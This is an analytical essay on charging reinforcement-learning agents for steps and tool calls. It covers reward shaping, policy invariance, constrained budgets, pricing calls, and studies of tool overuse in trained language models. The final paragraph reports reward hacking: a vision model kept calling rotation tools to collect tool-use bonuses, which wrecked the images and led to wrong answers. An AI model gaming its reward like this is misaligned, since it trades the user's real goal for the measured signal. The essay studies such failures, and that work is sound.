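The table also assumes that the agent can recognise the types. If it can't, a call on any question has an expected gain of 0.52/3, or about 0.173. At c = 0.15 this agent still calls on every question and loses no accuracy, but at c = 0.18 it never calls and loses 17.3 points of accuracy. So how selectively a charge removes calls depends on how well the agent can predict which calls will help.

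When one call prepares for another, its expected gain includes what the later call makes possible, minus the later charge. For example, a search might return a list that is useless until the agent opens a document from it, and the two calls together might raise the chance of success by 0.15. At c = 0.05 the charges total 0.10, so the agent makes both calls. At c = 0.08 they total 0.16, so it makes neither, although opening a document would be well worth the 0.08 charge if the agent already had the list.

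### A grid with two exits

*Making Complex Decisions*, chapter 17 of the third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, has a well-known example of a step cost changing the best policy. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid with four columns and three rows. The exit in the top right corner has a reward of +1, and the exit directly below it has −1. A wall fills the second square of the middle row. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1, and an agent that hits a wall stays where it is. Every square except the exits has the same reward, R(s), and there is no discounting.

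The chapter gives the optimal policy for R(s) = −0.04 and for four ranges of R(s). A negative R(s) is a step cost of c = −R(s), so we can calculate J and N for each policy. The last two columns below list them for an agent that begins at the start square.

| Reward per step, R(s) | Optimal policy | Chance of leaving by the +1 exit | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoids both exits | 0 | Never ends |
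| −0.0221 to 0 | Takes no risk of entering the −1 exit | 100% | 7.7 |
| −0.04 | Takes the long way round, with a small risk near the −1 exit | 98.6% | 6.7 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortest route to the +1 exit and accepts the risk | 97.3% | 6.4 |
| Below −1.6284 | Heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit | 11% | 5.0 |

Going down the table, the expected number of steps falls, and so does the chance of success once there is a step cost, as the proof requires. There are gaps between the ranges in the table, and the chapter mentions six other policies that are optimal for some value of R(s). The textbook's *Exercise 17.7* asks for all the thresholds and suggests first proving that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with R(s), as it does in J − cN.

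When steps cost little, the best policy is the risk-free one, which takes extra steps for a small gain in safety. In the square to the left of the −1 exit, the agent repeatedly moves away from the exit and into the wall until a slip carries it up or down, which takes five steps on average. With a step reward of −0.04, the agent instead goes up towards the top row, with a 10% chance on each move of slipping into the −1 exit. From the start square, this change lowers the expected task return from 1 to 0.973 and saves almost exactly one step on average, so it raises the total expected return once the step cost exceeds about 0.027.

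The book's range already ends at 0.0221 because its policies specify a move for every square, and at that step cost the best move changes in the square below the −1 exit. An agent that follows the risk-free policy from the start never enters that square, so the largest step cost that leaves its behavior unchanged can depend on where runs begin.

Gao (2021), in the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, lists each policy square by square and observes that the agent becomes more conservative as conditions improve. In the harshest range, Gao's policy has the agent head for the +1 exit from the square beside the −1 exit. Solving the equations shows that this is best only up to a step cost of about 1.65. At a step cost of 2, stepping straight into the −1 exit is better, with a value of −3.57 compared with −3.84 for moving up.

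The example's utilities vary with how each version assigns the rewards. Hahsler's *MDP* attaches them to moves instead of squares and doesn't charge the 0.04 for the move into an exit. This makes the start square worth 0.745, compared with 0.705 in the textbook. Every run that ends has one fewer charge, so all policies that reach an exit gain the same 0.04 and the thresholds between them don't change.

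### The exact condition for a known environment

The harmless-charge threshold compares whole policies, but we can also check a charge state by state, using a result from Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows exactly which changes of reward preserve the set of optimal policies in one known environment, assuming a discount factor below 1 and absorbing terminal states with no reward.

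Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies in that environment if and only if some function Ψ gives every state a number such that, for every state s and action a,

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under R₁. The average is over the next states that the environment can produce. Ψ is the value function of the new reward, so the condition says that the actions that were best before are the ones that are best now.

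Potential-based shaping always satisfies the condition, with Ψ equal to the old optimal values minus Φ. Many other reward changes satisfy it too, because it doesn't limit how far the other actions fall below Ψ. To apply the condition to a charge, we set R₂ = R − c(a), find the new optimal values and check which actions attain them.

On the four-place road with γ = 0.9, a step cost of 10 makes the reward −11 for each move between two places and 90 for the move into the goal. Going right everywhere gives Ψ = 90 at s₄, then −11 + 0.9 × 90 = 70 at s₃, 52 at s₂ and 35.8 at s₁. Turning back at s₄ would be worth −11 + 0.9 × 70 = 52, which is less than 90, and turning back at s₃ or s₂ is also worth less than going right. The step cost therefore passes the test, although no potential produces it.

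In the example with three types of question, we can treat calling and then answering as one action that ends the run. If an immediate answer is correct with probability q and a call adds g, the values after the charge are q + g − c with the call and q without it. Calling was the only optimal action before the charge, and it stays so only if c < g. For this to hold for all three types, c has to be below 0.02, the same threshold as before.

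Charging for a call that adds nothing fails the test at any positive c, because policy invariance requires every optimal action to stay optimal, even a useless call. We can relax the condition to allow tie-breaking by requiring only that at least one action in each state reaches Ψ and that every action that does was optimal before the charge. The charge then passes, because its only effect is that the agent stops making useless calls.

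The result also limits what we can learn about a charge from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates it for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function from what an agent does. Someone who knows the three gains and sees an optimal agent call on every question can conclude that c is at most 0.02, but can't tell whether it is 0.01 or 0.

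A charge that preserves the optimal policies can still affect an agent that doesn't always choose the best action. Skalse and colleagues also study Boltzmann-rational policies, which favor better actions but give every action some chance. With two actions whose values differ by d, such a policy chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. On type B questions, a charge of 0.05 reduces the advantage of calling from 0.10 to 0.05. At β = 20, the agent calls 88% of the time without the charge and 73% of the time with it, although calling is the best choice in both cases.

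For these policies, the only reward changes that have no effect are potential-based shaping, changes that keep the average reward of every action in every state the same, and combinations of the two. A charge can therefore have no effect even if it matches a potential only on average over the next states. The form that sometimes crashes and deletes a field is an example. If we know how often it crashes, and nothing the agent writes affects this, we can set each potential to the expected discounted total of the charges still to come. The step cost then matches the potential on average, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices.

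The averages depend on the environment's probabilities, so the match can fail when those probabilities change. A tool that adds 0.05 to the reward half the time and subtracts 0.05 otherwise has an average charge of zero. If it starts to subtract 0.05 three times out of four, the average charge becomes 0.025.

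## When the change is what the designer wants

One designer subtracts 0.05 from the reward for every tool call because each call costs money. Another subtracts the same amount because an early version of the agent kept making pointless calls. The two rewards are identical, so they have the same optimal policies. But if the agent gives up a little accuracy to make fewer calls, the trade may be worthwhile for the first designer, while the second gets no benefit from it.

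Let κ be what one step or action really costs the designer, in units of task reward. The designer's objective is then J(π) − κN(π), so κ belongs in the task reward. A charge of c consists of the real cost κ plus an extra charge of c − κ, and only the extra charge is shaping. Policy invariance is the right test only for the extra charge, because applying it to κ would compare the agent with a task reward that omits something the designer cares about. If κ is 0, the whole charge is shaping, and any task return it takes away from the best policy is an error.

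Knox, Allievi and colleagues make the same distinction for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They follow the textbook advice that a reward should measure outcomes and leave the agent to work out how to achieve them. Fuel use is an outcome, since someone pays for it. A correctly weighted fuel cost might discourage hard acceleration, but it would rarely stop a car from accelerating to avoid a collision, because the collision penalty is so much larger. One of the published reward functions they reviewed penalised changing lanes, which could keep a car close to an unpredictable pedestrian when moving over would be safer. They found shaping of this general kind in 13 of 19 publications. They examined 8 of those in detail, and none explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward.

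### Tasks in which the step cost is the goal

In a shortest-path problem, the objective is to minimize the total cost of reaching a destination. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis study the version in which each choice determines only the probabilities of the next state. They trace it to Eaton and Zadeh, who wanted to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. If the state consists of the pursuer's and target's positions, the problem is to reach a fixed destination. With a reward of −1 per step, the return is minus the time taken, so the step cost is the whole objective.

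The size of the step cost doesn't matter in such a task. Rewards of −1 and −10 per step give the same ranking of policies, because every acceptable policy reaches the destination and there is no other reward to weigh against time. The size starts to matter once the agent can also fail or quit.

The step cost can also give an infinite total cost to policies that may never reach the destination. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call a policy proper if it reaches the destination with probability one from every state. They assume that at least one proper policy exists and that every fixed policy that isn't proper has an infinite cost from some state. If each state also has finitely many choices, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and some proper policy is optimal.

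The second assumption fails if waiting carries no penalty. Suppose an agent can wait for a reward of 0 or finish for a reward of 1, with no discounting. The value v of its state must satisfy v = max(v, 1), which holds for every v ≥ 1. An algorithm that starts with an estimate of 5 will never correct it, and will rate waiting above finishing. With a penalty of 0.01 for waiting, the equation becomes v = max(v − 0.01, 1), whose only solution is v = 1.

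### Paying for information

Decision theorists have long weighed the value of information against what must be given up to get it. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this idea from Howard's 1966 theory of the value of information to Russell and Wefald, who applied it to a program's own computations. For example, a Go program can simulate more games before it moves. Each simulation takes time but may reveal a better move.

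In their model, the state is the list of computation results so far. The agent either runs another computation, which subtracts c from its reward, or stops and takes the option that looks best. The value of a policy is the expected quality of the final choice minus c times the expected number of computations, which is J − cN again.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) states that the agent should stop when no computation has a positive value. A computation's value is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computations this involves. The definition has to include the later computations because the first may be useless without them, as in the earlier example of a search whose results are useless until the agent opens a document. A rule that looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too soon, but Hay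 and colleagues prove that it never continues when the best policy would stop.

They also prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. If an agent's best guess is right 60% of the time, perfect information is worth at most 0.40, so at 0.05 per call the best policy makes at most 8 calls on average.

A single run can be much longer than average. In an example from the same paper, one option succeeds half the time. The other, which the agent can simulate, succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. At c = 0.005, the best policy is to simulate until successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average. But any two simulations cancel out with probability 4/9, which leaves the agent with as much reason to continue as it had before them. About 1.7% of runs take more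 than 10 simulations. Roughly one in 660 takes 18 or more, for a total charge of at least 0.09, although learning the second option's exact success rate was worth only 0.083 at the start. So a designer can't conclude from one very long run that the charge is too low.

### A charge for switching skills

Some agents learn a set of skills, known as options, each of which runs for several steps before the agent chooses again. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) argues that skills are useful because choosing takes computation, and an agent that keeps to one skill chooses less often. The paper therefore subtracts a "deliberation cost" from the reward each time the agent ends a skill, so the agent benefits from ending one only if the alternatives are better by more than that amount.

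Without the charge, the agents soon learned to end every skill after one step, which defeats the purpose of having skills. Higher charges made skills last longer. In the Atari game Amidar, where the player moves along a grid of paths, an agent trained with the charge ended its skills mainly at intersections, where there was something to decide.

The final scores in four games follow a less clear pattern. In one version of the method, the agent considers only the penalty for the switch it is about to make, while in the other it also considers the penalties for later switches.

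| Charge per switch | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.020, this switch only | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.005, later switches too | 323 | 3,200 | 407 | 0 |
| 0.010, later switches too | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
| 0.025, later switches too | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |

Some charges improved all four scores, while others made two of them worse. With one score per setting, it's hard to say how much of this is chance.

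A charge can't raise the highest score any policy can reach, so any real improvement must come from easier learning. The charge therefore worked as shaping in these experiments, even though Harb and colleagues justified it as a real cost. They chose its size to suit the scale of the games' rewards and didn't measure the computation it saved. Their results support the charge as a training aid at some settings, but don't show whether its size matched the real cost of computation.

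### A price and a limit

Harb and colleagues first wrote their goal as a limit on the total deliberation cost. They replaced the limit with a charge because the usual way of solving the constrained problem didn't suit their learning method. The limit and the charge are closely related through the theory of constrained Markov decision processes. In our terms, the constrained problem is to maximise J(π) among policies with N(π) ≤ B, where B is the budget.

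The standard approach is to maximise J(π) − c(N(π) − B) instead, where c is a Lagrange multiplier. Since cB is the same for every policy, this ranks policies as J − cN does, so the multiplier is a per-action cost. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* develops this approach for total expected costs and gives conditions under which the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same optimal value.

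We can prove one direction in a few lines. Let π be optimal at some charge c ≥ 0, and let π′ be any policy whose count is no greater. Then

```
J(π) − c N(π)  ≥  J(π′) − c N(π′)

J(π) − J(π′)   ≥  c ( N(π) − N(π′) )  ≥  0
```

So no policy that makes as many calls or fewer has a higher task return. In the example with three types of question, where a call raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.02, 0.10 or 0.40, a charge of 0.05 leads to 67 calls per 100 questions. No other use of 67 or fewer calls would give more correct answers. If 0.05 is not the true price of a call, 67 may be the wrong number of calls, but an optimal agent still makes them where they help most.

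### Limits that require a mixture

Going the other way, from a budget to a charge, is less straightforward. In the same example, charges between 0.02 and 0.10 give 67 calls per 100 questions, and charges between 0.10 and 0.40 give 33. If the budget is 50 calls per 100 questions, the best policy calls on every type C question and a random half of type B questions. This policy loses 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 4.0 for calling only on type C.

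At c = 0.10 this mixture is optimal, but so are calling on every type B question and calling on none. No charge can make the mixture the only optimal policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, points out that finding the right multiplier and then solving the ordinary problem is therefore not enough, since the solution may well be one of the extremes.

These mixtures are simple. *Age Minimization with Energy and Distortion Constraints* (2023) considers a system that has to keep its information fresh on limited energy. An optimal policy for this system mixes two deterministic policies that differ in at most one state and are both optimal under the same penalty on energy use. With several limits, according to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, some optimal policy needs at most one more action per limit than a deterministic policy.

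It also matters whether a limit applies to the average or to every run. In an earlier example, an agent succeeded 50% of the time with no calls, 55% with one and 80% with two. If the limit is an average of one call per run, the agent does best by choosing at random, with equal odds, between no calls and two, which gives 65%. If no run may use more than one call, the agent can succeed at most 55% of the time.

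A shared limit also makes separate decisions depend on each other. In the blog post's example, an agent starts on the left with probability β and otherwise on the right, and only its first step counts. Starting on the right adds 1 to the objective and 1 to a balance that mustn't be negative on average. On the left, the agent can stay, which changes neither, or move right, which adds 1 to the objective but takes 1 from the balance. If half the runs start on the left, the agent can always move. If three quarters do, it can move only a third of the time. So the best behaviour on the left depends on how often runs start there. In the same way, whether to use one of today's remaining searches on a question depends on what other questions will arrive. If each search instead subtracts a fixed amount from the reward, the agent can decide each question separately.

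Randomising may be unacceptable to the people affected. The blog post mentions accountability and explainability, and a user might ask why the agent checked one answer and not another just like it. But avoiding randomness can be difficult, because deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on all large problems.

A designer can search for the right penalty during training by raising it while the agent is over the limit and lowering it while the agent is under. According to the blog post, it matters how quickly the penalty changes relative to the policy. In its simulation with one state and two actions, the policy converged to the right mixture of actions when the penalty changed quickly and the policy slowly. With the speeds reversed, the policy kept swinging between the extremes, presumably because an agent that adapts fully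 to each penalty has no reason to settle in between.

### When a limit is easier to state

A limit is the natural choice when a resource can run out, such as battery charge or a provider's quota of 1,000 searches a day. A per-use cost is easier when each use is billed separately. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) formulates the same search problem both ways. Each computation has an immediate cost in the first version, while in the second the budget is fixed, the state includes the amount that remains, and the agent can choose only computations that fit within that amount.

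An agent can't exceed a budget of the second kind, but it has no reason to leave any of it unused. If it can make one call per question without a penalty, it will call on type A questions to gain 0.02, even if each call costs the designer 0.05. A designer who has a quota and also pays for each call therefore needs both a limit and a per-call penalty.

A limit on calls also implies a per-call cost, which the designer can check. With a budget of 50 calls per 100 questions, the implied cost is 0.10, because one more call would go to a type B question and gain that much. If a call actually costs 0.02 and the designer chose the budget freely, the budget is too low. If a provider imposed the quota, each call costs 0.10 even if the provider charges nothing, because it uses up a call that would have gained 0.10 on another question.

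### Estimating the true price

To judge a charge, the designer needs an estimate of κ. Suppose a correct answer is worth $2. A tool call costs 2 cents in fees and keeps a user waiting for 4 seconds, and the designer values each second at 2 cents. The call therefore costs 10 cents, a twentieth of the value of a correct answer, so κ = 0.05. Knox and colleagues likewise suggest money as the unit for rewards in autonomous driving.

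The designer can check their estimate of κ by asking how much success they would give up to save one action. If κ is 0.05, they should be willing to let accuracy fall from 80% to 75% to save one call per question, and should regard 20 calls as cancelling out one correct answer. If either trade seems absurd, the estimate is wrong.

Knox and colleagues applied a similar test to driving. For nine published reward functions, they compared leaving a car parked with a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. They then calculated how often a car could crash before leaving it parked became the better choice. Under all nine, it could crash at least as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver, by their rough estimate. (One reward function came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.) Probably none of the designers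 held these views. A designer can set weights that imply a bizarre trade-off without noticing, but working out a few such trade-offs takes only minutes.

The designer should also check that the count N tracks use of the resource. An agent charged per call might replace five short queries with one enormous query that uses more of the resource than all five. A charge per question put to a user may miss the cost of waiting for a reply, and *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) notes that the best choice between asking and acting can depend on that cost. Two charges can also overlap. If a charge of 0.05 per call already includes the user's waiting time, a step cost that also covers time penalizes the agent twice for the same seconds.

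Step duration and the discount factor also change how much a penalty weighs against success. If a designer halves the duration of a step and leaves the step cost at 0.01, the total penalty per minute doubles. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on the last of 100 steps is worth only 0.37 at the start. A penalty of 0.05 on the first step then equals about 0.135 of a success, nearly three times the intended 0.05. In a continuing task with discounting, a constant step cost lowers every policy's return equally, so it can't express a trade-off between time and success.

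Many designers skip this work and adjust the weights until the agent behaves well, as did all eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues. This is reasonable for tuning shaping, but it's risky when setting a charge for an action. Suppose an undertrained agent makes too many calls because it hasn't learned which ones help, and the designer reduces them by raising the charge from 0.05 to 0.15. With more training, the agent learns which calls help, but the higher charge stops it from making some that are worth far more than they cost.

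### A charge below, at or above the true price

The table compares three charges in the three-type example with κ = 0.05. All figures are per 100 questions, and the last three columns are in units of one correct answer.

| Charge c | Types on which the agent calls | Correct answers gained by calling | Real cost of the calls | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | A, B and C | 17.3 | 5.0 | 12.3 |
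| 0.05 | B and C | 16.7 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.15 | C | 13.3 | 1.7 | 11.7 |

At c = 0.01, the agent gives the most correct answers, but the calls on type A cost more than they gain. At c = 0.15, it saves money but loses too many correct answers. The net gain is highest at c = κ, where the agent's objective is the same as the designer's.

The loss from a wrong charge has a simple bound. Let J_c and N_c be the task return and count of the best policy at charge c, and J_κ and N_κ those of the best policy at the true price. Since the first policy is optimal at c, J_κ − J_c is at most c(N_κ − N_c). Subtracting the real cost of the extra actions, κ(N_κ − N_c), gives

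loss ≤ (c − κ)(N_κ − N_c).

So the designer loses at most the error in c times the resulting change in the count. At c = 0.15, the bound is 0.10 × 33.3, or 3.3 correct answers per 100 questions, and the actual loss is 1.7.

Small errors in the charge often do little harm. Any charge between 0.02 and 0.10 gives the best policy in this example. If the gains from calling are instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, the average loss per question is 1.25(c − κ)². An error of 0.05 in either direction then loses about 0.3 correct answers per 100 questions, and an error of 0.10 loses 1.25. A rough estimate of κ is good enough here, but it's less safe when the agent can't tell the questions apart. In the three-type example, such an agent stops calling altogether once c passes about 0.173, and the whole net gain of 12.3 disappears.

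A charge equal to κ can still cause trouble early in training. An agent that hasn't learned to use a tool gains nothing from calling it, so the charge may teach it never to call the tool, and it then gets no practice. Knox and colleagues discuss the same problem with collision penalties, where a car that drives badly may correctly learn to stay parked. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true size as the driving improves. The temporary reduction is shaping, and it no longer affects the best policy once it ends. For a tool call, the designer would raise c from 0 to κ. Behboudian and colleagues' method instead fades added advice out completely, which is right for the charge only if κ is 0.

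### Why not always use a potential?

A penalty meant only to speed up learning should be potential-based, since only that kind of shaping is safe in every environment, and designers don't have to estimate κ to use it. Lane-keeping penalties and similar hints would do less damage in that form. Designers who can't find a suitable potential can gradually remove the hint during training instead.

When the cost is real, the advice defeats the purpose of charging for calls. If the task reward leaves out their price, an optimal policy may spend $10 on calls to gain a cent's worth of accuracy, and adding a potential keeps that policy optimal. So does refunding the charges at the end of each run. The designer can instead put κ in the task reward and add a potential, perhaps one that estimates how close the agent is to an answer. The guarantee then applies to an objective that includes the price of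 calls.

The objection is still a useful warning, because designers can describe almost any habit they dislike as a cost. They could defend the lane-change penalty, for example, as a charge for tyre wear. One test is whether the designer would still pay to make an agent that already performs perfectly take the action less often. To reduce tyre wear, they might pay a fraction of a cent per lane change avoided. If the penalty is a thousand times larger than that, nearly all of it is shaping.

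A charge can also combine a real cost with a deterrent. If a call really costs 0.02 and the designer charges 0.05 to discourage careless use, 0.02 belongs in the task reward, and the other 0.03 needs the same scrutiny as any other shaping reward. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the two parts separately and reporting the return with and without shaping. For a charge on calls, it also helps to report accuracy and the number of calls, so that readers who price calls differently can work out the net gain.

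## Tool-call and question charges in trained language models

When a language model learns to use tools by reinforcement learning, its reward usually depends only on the final answer. Extra calls then don't lower the reward, and the number of calls tends to grow. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter. Its average number of calls on competition problems set aside for testing rose from 2.2 to 6.8 during training.

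Many calls are unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues also gave 16 models school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. On questions that a model usually answered correctly without tools, it still made about 0.9 calls per question on average, and most models became less accurate when they had the tool. The drop is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the team used the same tool-free scores to select the easy questions and as the baseline for comparison, so some questions may have counted as easy only because the model got lucky on them. But if some calls do harm, a charge can raise accuracy by correcting a flaw left by training.

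### Charging only correct answers

To reduce the calls, Zeng and colleagues took models that had already trained on the outcome alone and trained them further with a different reward. For a run with n calls, it is

- 1 − 0.05n if the answer is correct
- −1 if the answer is wrong.

A run can have at most 16 rounds of tool use, so the lowest reward for a correct answer is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Every correct answer therefore gets a higher reward than every wrong one. During training, the 7B model's average number of calls fell from 6.83 to 2.77. The table compares the models on GSM8K and on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

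| Model and benchmark | Calls: outcome only | Calls: with charge | Accuracy: outcome only | Accuracy: with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 2.2 | 0.3 | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 40.0% | 35.8% |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 23.3% | 24.2% |
| 32B, GSM8K | 0.5 | 0.1 | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 56.9% | 59.2% |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 54.7% | 53.3% |

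Averaged over the three benchmarks, calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 at 7B and from 2.6 to 1.1 at 32B. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points at 7B and rose by 0.6 at 32B. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the larger model, 2.8 calls before the change and a gain of 0.9 points.)

The largest loss, 4.2 points on AIME 2024, is 10 answers out of 240 (30 problems, each answered 8 times). Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The charged models also had extra training, which may have offset some loss of accuracy from the charge.

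A more serious doubt comes from an appendix that tests the same reward at 7B with three sampling settings. The averages there are 4.7 to 5.1 calls, close to the 5.1 without a charge. The average in the main results is 1.7, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The same team also reduced calls without a per-call charge. They collected pairs of answers to the same question, one with few calls and one with many, and trained models to prefer the one with few. On GSM8K, a 32B model's calls fell from 2.5 to 0.5 and its accuracy rose from 87% to 94%, so at least in that model, many of the calls were unnecessary.

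### Which calls still pay

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p if it answers at once and with probability q if it makes one call first. Under the reward above, the two options are worth

```
no call:   p − (1 − p)        =  2p − 1

one call:  0.95q − (1 − q)    =  1.95q − 1
```

The call raises expected reward if q is greater than 2p/1.95, or about 1.026p. If the charge also applied to wrong answers, the expected reward with one call would be 2q − 1 − 0.05, and the threshold for q would be p + 0.025.

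| Success without the call, p | Success needed if only correct answers carry the charge | Success needed if all answers carry it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.103 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.513 | 0.525 |
| 0.9 | 0.923 | 0.925 |

The two rules hardly differ on questions that the agent nearly always gets right. On hard questions, charging only correct answers makes the expected charge about ten times smaller, because the agent will probably fail and be charged nothing. This removes the incentive to give up that a step cost created in the quitting example.

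The leniency is less desirable if every call costs real money. An agent that makes 16 calls and has a 10% chance of success has an expected charge of only 0.08, but the provider bills for all 16 calls. Agents also make many of their calls on hard questions. The 7B model trained without a charge made 8.6 calls per problem on AIME 2025 and answered less than a quarter of the problems correctly.

Rewarding every correct answer more than every wrong one also doesn't ensure that the agent makes every call that would improve its accuracy. It still skips a call that would raise its success rate from 0.90 to 0.92, because 1.95 × 0.92 is less than 2 × 0.90.

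The effect of a charge also depends on the scale of the reward. Correct and wrong answers differ by 2 here, so a charge of 0.05 is 2.5% of that difference. In the earlier examples, where a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, the same charge was 5% of the difference.

### Scaling the penalty by difficulty

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, object to any uniform penalty. Among other methods, they criticize OTC (Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose reward combines correctness with efficient use of tool calls. They argue that a strong penalty early in training may teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help.

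Their own method, Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization (EAPO), has the model attempt each question 16 times. In at least two of the attempts the software forbids and disables tools, so the group shows whether the model can manage alone. The reward R for each attempt is then multiplied by

d + (1 − d) · e^(−β(n − m)),

where d is the share of wrong answers in the group, n is the number of calls in this attempt, and m is the smallest number in any correct attempt. An attempt without tools keeps its full reward. In the main experiments β is 1.

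A correct answer with one call more than the minimum keeps 84% of its reward if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, but only 41% if 15 are. To compare this with the break-even points above, we can suppose that most attempts use no tools, so that d is about 1 − p. A call then has to raise the success rate from 0.1 to 0.107, or from 0.5 to 0.73, to break even. At p = 0.9, even a call that makes success certain does not break even. EAPO therefore penalizes calls lightly on hard questions, as intended, but on easy ones it penalizes them far more than a charge of 0.05 does.

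(The formula has an odd effect on badly formatted answers, for which R is −1. Multiplying −1 by a fraction brings it closer to zero, so extra calls make the punishment smaller. With 15 correct answers in the group, a badly formatted attempt with one call gets −0.41 instead of −1.)

Chen and colleagues trained 3B and 7B Qwen models and an 8B Llama model, and compared EAPO with GRPO, a standard training method that had no call penalty here. Over nine benchmarks, the EAPO models' average performance was 10%, 7% and 10% higher in relative terms, and they made 18%, 18% and 25% fewer calls. For the 7B model, the 7% gain is about 4 points.

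Nearly all of the 7B model's saving came from questions that required searching Wikipedia, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 and F1, a measure of how well an answer's words match the reference, rose from 46.8 to 51.6. On maths, calls went from 0.96 to 0.99. The original model scored 90.2% on GSM8K without tools, while the trained model scored 92.0% but still made 1.01 calls per question. Under EAPO's reward, a call clearly loses more than such a small gain in accuracy adds. The model had evidently not found the best policy for its reward, perhaps because training began with 10,000 examples that taught it to use tools.

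EAPO also changes how strongly the model learns from each word of its output, so the comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the penalty. An ablation, which removes one component at a time, is more informative. Without the penalty, the 7B model made 3.49 calls instead of 1.99 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, and its F1 fell from 54.1 to 51.2. On a maths benchmark, removing the penalty barely changed the number of calls, but accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.6%. The penalty seems to have helped the model find policies that give better answers, as well as ones that make fewer calls.

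The team also varied β. Moderate values improved performance and large ones reduced it, but the value made little difference in roughly the first 25 training steps. That fits the design, since a model that is usually wrong has a d close to 1 and hardly any penalty. The experiments support having a penalty of this kind, but because the main comparison doesn't include OTC or any other uniform charge, they don't test the paper's central claim that scaling the penalty by difficulty works better than leaving it uniform.

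### Charging only above a budget

A designer can also let the agent make a certain number of calls without penalty. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20 simulated services, such as a bank and a calendar, and rewarded them for completing the steps of a reference solution. This reward encouraged extra calls, because more calls meant more chances to match a step, so the researchers needed a penalty.

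If the reference solution has g calls, the budget B is g plus half of g, rounded up. The penalty for n calls is

0.15 × 0.5 × max(0, n − B)/B.

A task with four reference calls has a budget of six. The fifth and sixth calls carry no penalty, and each later one reduces the reward by 0.0125. Completing one of the four steps adds 0.125, so a seventh call raises the expected reward if it has more than a 10% chance of completing a missing step, leaving aside the other parts of the reward.

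One of those other parts can lower the agent's reward by more than the official penalty does. It adds 0.2 times the share of calls that use a tool from the reference solution. Adding one irrelevant call to four relevant ones lowers that share to 80% and the reward by 0.04, even though the agent is still within budget. Repeating a relevant tool doesn't lower the share.

All four models, with 4B to 8B parameters, improved on three tool-use benchmarks: BFCL (multi-step function calls), τ²-bench (conversations with a simulated customer) and T-Eval (general tool skills). Two of the models barely improved on BFCL. The team also retrained the 4B model with different penalties to test the budget itself.

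| Penalty for extra calls | BFCL | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Above the reference number | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| Above the reference number plus half | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |

The stricter budget did worse than no penalty on two of the three benchmarks, probably because agents often need a call or two to look around before they act. But these results come from one model, and its BFCL score is unstable. That score fell by 6.4 points when the team regenerated the training data with a different language model, and the paper describes the results of that comparison as within noise. The gap between the two budgets is only slightly larger, at 6.6 points.

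Abdelaziz and colleagues report no call counts, so we can't say how many calls the penalty saved. But it shrank towards zero during training in three of the four models, which suggests that those models exceeded their budgets less. The method also needs a reference solution for every task, which synthetic data include but real users' requests don't.

*Thinking with Programming Vision* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used a budget for a similar reason. Its model, CodeVision, answers questions about images that may be rotated, flipped or too small to read. It earns a bonus for using the tools a task requires. Without penalties, the model learned to collect bonuses much as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent did. In one example, it rotated an image correctly and then kept calling other rotation tools, which spoiled the image and led to a wrong answer.

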